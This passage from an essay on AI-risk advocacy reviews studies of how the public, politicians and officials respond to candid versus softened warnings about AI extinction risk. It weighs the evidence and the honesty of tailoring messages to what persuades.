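Warnings about extinction do badly with the public when they have to compete with other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

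Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public," but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They compared messages with one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. They also relied on what people said would move them, and nobody in the test signed or sent anything. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about losing their jobs rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests. PauseAI's attempt to recruit artists through copyright also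 showed that people can care about a subject and still not join a campaign.

Another weakness is that each theme had only three messages. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's overall result. People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Better wording might also have improved the result for the existential risk theme, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme usually mattered more than the wording.

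Trippenbach and colleagues suggested three reasons why warnings about extinction do so poorly: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth becomes dramatic, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their lives. Psychologists have evidence for all three tendencies in other settings, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for them in warnings about AI.

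They advised starting with jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to pass laws that would also help against larger dangers, for example by requiring safety tests before release and independent audits. They warned that campaigns might instead stall at small measures like age limits for chatbots.

Other critics of candid messaging worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none. Then they asked about AI's capacity to cause various outcomes. In two experiments they also asked how likely those outcomes were and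 how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Field's experiment had about 22 readers per passage, so it could easily have missed a change of that size.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They didn't find the same drop in a third, larger experiment. Whatever people read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

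This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, but it concerns what people believed minutes after reading some headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence does not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The machine learning researcher who complained that politicians remember only a few items from any meeting could still be right.

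A candid talk in person can also change beliefs, at least among people who choose to attend. Soares spoke at Harvard on March 11, 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

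| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers' answers fit Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains some scepticism. But this audience was not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt they were supposed to. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Kestin and Soares also didn't test a softened talk, so they couldn't tell whether one about bioweapons or cheating chatbots would have raised the estimates more.

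### Officials and other prominent readers

Before their book came out, Soares and his co-author asked prominent people to endorse it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares called the response much better than he had expected and "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready for blunt warnings. The most striking response came from national security professionals. Soares thought they had approached only seven, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time.

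Soares also described how selective the rest of the evidence was. He and Yudkowsky got few replies from the famous people they emailed without an introduction. They did much better with people they could reach through a distant personal connection, such as a friend's childhood friend, and most of those people offered an endorsement. He couldn't recall any of these attempts failing, but said that a few probably had and that their table of attempts had become disorganized. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some of the officials praised the book privately.

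Dana mainly speaks to AI researchers and officials, the groups least willing to support the book in public. Their refusals don't mean they disagreed with it, because officials have many reasons to avoid endorsing books. Still, the endorsements are weak evidence of how either group would respond to her. Endorsing a book is at least a public act, which is more than most of the surveys measured, but it doesn't require agreeing with the title. Also, nobody sent the same people a milder book for comparison.

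A friend of Soares who had disagreed with him and had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of where the Overton window was. The friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been blunter.

ControlAI says in its *2025 Impact report* that it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians "without mincing words" in little more than a year. Over 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition, and the House of Lords held two debates. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the cause signed the group's statement after a meeting. About three staff worked directly on the outreach in Britain, and they began with no contacts in Parliament.

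That is hard to reconcile with the fear that officials will dismiss anyone who mentions extinction, but it doesn't establish that candor works better than the alternatives. The 48.5% is a share of the politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they may have been more open to the message than their colleagues. A politician also risks much less by signing a statement than by voting for an unpopular law. The coalition also describes superintelligence as a national security threat, which is milder than talking about extinction and which lawmakers can endorse for other reasons.

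In the United States, the evidence is mostly counts of what politicians say. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to search for every member of Congress's public statements about AI and another to score them. Roughly 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. Seven of the 21 on the published list were worried only or mainly about losing a race to China, which is close to the opposite of what Dana wants them to worry about. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members.

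By July the head of CeSIA cited a count of 40 current members, about 7% of Congress, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The earlier count used different methods and criteria, so the two don't show that the number doubled in six months. He also said the number had grown from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling every five and a half months. If a handful means five, reaching 40 took three doublings, or about one every 14 months, so the faster rate can only describe a more recent period. He thought most of these members had barely begun to engage with the problem, and counted only about three who had gone much further.

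Neither count shows what persuaded anyone. Representative Don Beyer, who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that even a one-in-1,000 chance of human extinction would be worth taking seriously. Soares considers that kind of argument damaging, but Beyer finds it convincing enough to repeat. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office. Like the official at Soares's dinner, Crane raised the subject himself, and he could have got the idea from a blunt briefing, a mild one or a film.

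Officials can also understand a candid warning without drawing the conclusion its author hoped for. JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI development soon goes out of control. Shortly afterwards, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be escaping control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign because Vance seemed set on racing China, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had at least discussed the real problem.

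### When listeners find out

None of these studies measured what happens to trust when listeners learn that a speaker held something back. Soares thinks people can often sense that a softened message is "fishy", but he hasn't tested this. The closest experiments are about negotiation.

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers and colleagues examined *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, someone selling a car that often won't start might say that it started perfectly on a freezing morning last week. Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, and found that paltering was common among negotiators and that many preferred it to lying outright.

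People who had paltered, meaning they had used true statements to mislead, judged their conduct by whether the statements were true, while the people they had misled judged it by the impression the statements gave. Negotiators who paltered were likely to get a better deal than those who told the truth, but they also ran a greater risk of reaching no deal and of damaging their reputations. Listeners thought worse of paltering when it came in answer to a direct question.

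The student might react the same way if he learned what Dana believes. He would remember choosing a thesis because of what she said about stop signs, even if she remembered that all of it was true. The result about direct questions also suggests that she would lose more trust by dodging a question about extinction than by never raising the subject.

The student may react more mildly, though, because a car seller profits at the buyer's expense, while Dana was trying to keep him alive. He may think she was being tactful, or agree that he wouldn't have listened. He may also never find out, in which case the harm falls on nobody in particular. But he trusted her as a teacher, and people expect more openness from teachers than from car sellers.

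Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether softening a warning damages trust. They could randomly assign people to hear a softened talk or a candid one, then tell half of each group what the speaker most fears. A week later, everyone would hear a second warning from the same speaker and say how much they trusted it. If softening damages trust only when people find out, trust would be lower mainly among those who heard the softened talk and then learned what the speaker most feared. If Soares is right that people sense softening anyway, trust would also be lower among those who heard the softened talk and were told nothing.

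### Why rising capabilities confuse the comparison

Suppose Dana gave her softened talk to 100 people in 2022 and 10 of them took an interest. In 2026 she tells 100 similar people that she expects AI to kill everyone, and 30 take an interest. AI improved enormously in between, so she can't tell from these results whether candor helped. If the softened talk would have interested 40 people in 2026, she has switched to a less effective message, and the increase came from better AI.

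Much of the evidence that people cite may be out of date. Researchers in 2022 disliked speculation, but a warning that sounded speculative then may now sound like current events. Kestin and Soares noted that the median machine learning researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, compared with about 50% for their audience before the talk. They named AI progress since 2023 as one possible reason for the gap, along with differences between the two groups and in the wording of the question. Comparisons between the veto of SB 1047 and the laws that passed later have the same problem.

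Events have also moved Congress directly. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a new model the same day, and that OpenAI's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. About a week later, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described lawmakers from both parties proposing policies after several high-profile cyber incidents, amid fears that developers were losing control of their models. A campaigner who had begun giving candid briefings that summer would have seen lawmakers' interest rise whether or not the briefings helped.

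Advocates can't isolate the effect of their messaging by subtracting the effect of better AI, because the two interact. People may be persuaded only once they have both seen a frightening incident and heard why it matters. Years of softened messaging might even have prepared officials to accept candid messages later, in which case anyone comparing 2022 with 2026 would credit candor with the effects of both kinds of message.

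Testing both messages over the same period avoids most of these problems. ControlAI could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to open with extinction or with cyberattacks, then compare how many politicians in each group sign. Both groups would have seen the same news. The staff would have to be sincerely concerned about both risks, and to answer truthfully if a politician in the cyberattack group asked what worried them most.

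### Why persuading people doesn't make a message honest

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only which message works. Suppose Dana and Tom each tell a crowd, in the same words, that AI could take their children's jobs, and the same number of people sign a petition. Tom is worried about jobs, while Dana isn't and chose the subject because it tested well. Their messages were equally persuasive, but only Tom's was an honest account of why he was speaking.

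Trippenbach and colleagues nearly address this problem in a footnote to readers from the AI safety community. They expect those readers to be surprised by the results, because "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger." They then recommend using a different message to move everyone else to action. They published the strategy openly, and campaigners who care about jobs and children can follow it without deceiving anyone. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children probably won't have read the footnote. If the organizers mainly fear extinction, they would need to tell the parent so.

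A candid message doesn't become more honest by persuading people, either. Soares told the Harvard audience what he believed, and he would have been just as honest if their estimates hadn't gone up. The increase isn't evidence that his belief is true, because a confident speaker can raise an audience's estimate of a danger that doesn't exist, and people may be particularly easy to persuade about a subject that is new to them. The ten self-described experts either kept their estimates or lowered them, though ten is too few to prove much.

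Soares says people regularly accuse him of trying to escape a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. If candid messages are also the most persuasive, speakers like Dana won't face that trade-off. If softened messages work better, these speakers will have to decide how much persuasiveness to give up to be candid. Dana could use an experiment to estimate how many signatures she would lose by mentioning extinction, but she would still have to judge whether she is entitled to collect the extra signatures from people who don't know what she wants them for.
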